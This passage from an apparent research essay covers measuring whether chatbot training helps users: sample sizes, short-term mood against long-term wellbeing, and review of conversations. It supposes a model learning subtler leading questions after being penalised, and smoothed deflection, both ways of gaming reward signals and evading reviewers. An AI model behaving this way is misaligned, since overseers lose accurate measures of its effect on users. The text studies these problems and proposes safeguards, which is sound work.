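The developer would need about 200 answers per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 54% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. If a third of users don't answer, as in the breakup trial, that means asking about 300 users per checkpoint. Detecting the rise from 50% to 54% would take about 2,400 answers per checkpoint. Readers could detect the corresponding rise in engaging conversations, from 50% to 70%, with about 90 transcripts per checkpoint, if their judgments were accurate.

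Kirk and colleagues report the closest measured case of short-term and long-term signals diverging. The friendship-seeking versions of their model improved people's mood during a conversation more than the colder versions did. After a month, standard scales showed no difference in emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The researchers set each version's behaviour in advance and didn't train it on mood, so the study shows that the two kinds of measure can diverge but not that training would cause this.

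When the curves diverge, the most informative conversations are those with a high reward and a poor later report. If the developer finds many gradual changes of subject among them, smoothed deflection is a likely cause. Reviewers should also read some conversations on which all the signals agree, in case the signals share an error, and some from users who never answered the questionnaire.

Reading these conversations stops being an independent check once the findings guide training. Suppose the readers notice many leading questions, and the developer adds a penalty for them. A later fall in the readers' count could mean that the model has found a subtler way to ask. Similarly, *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* used conversations with its difficult simulated users to train a small model, then tested the model on the same simulator. The model's scores improved, but the simulator was no longer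 an independent check.

Using a signal only to choose the best checkpoint still makes it less independent. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each has 200 answers, the measured success rate of the one that looks best will be too high by up to about 9 percentage points on average, according to the earlier formula for selected errors. The developer can correct for this by surveying a new group of users about the chosen checkpoint. For the next round of training, new readers could look for different signs of evasion, and a different language model could play the simulated users. The earlier results from *EIBench* suggest that changing the model matters, since one trained chatbot kept only about half of its improvement when another model played the user.
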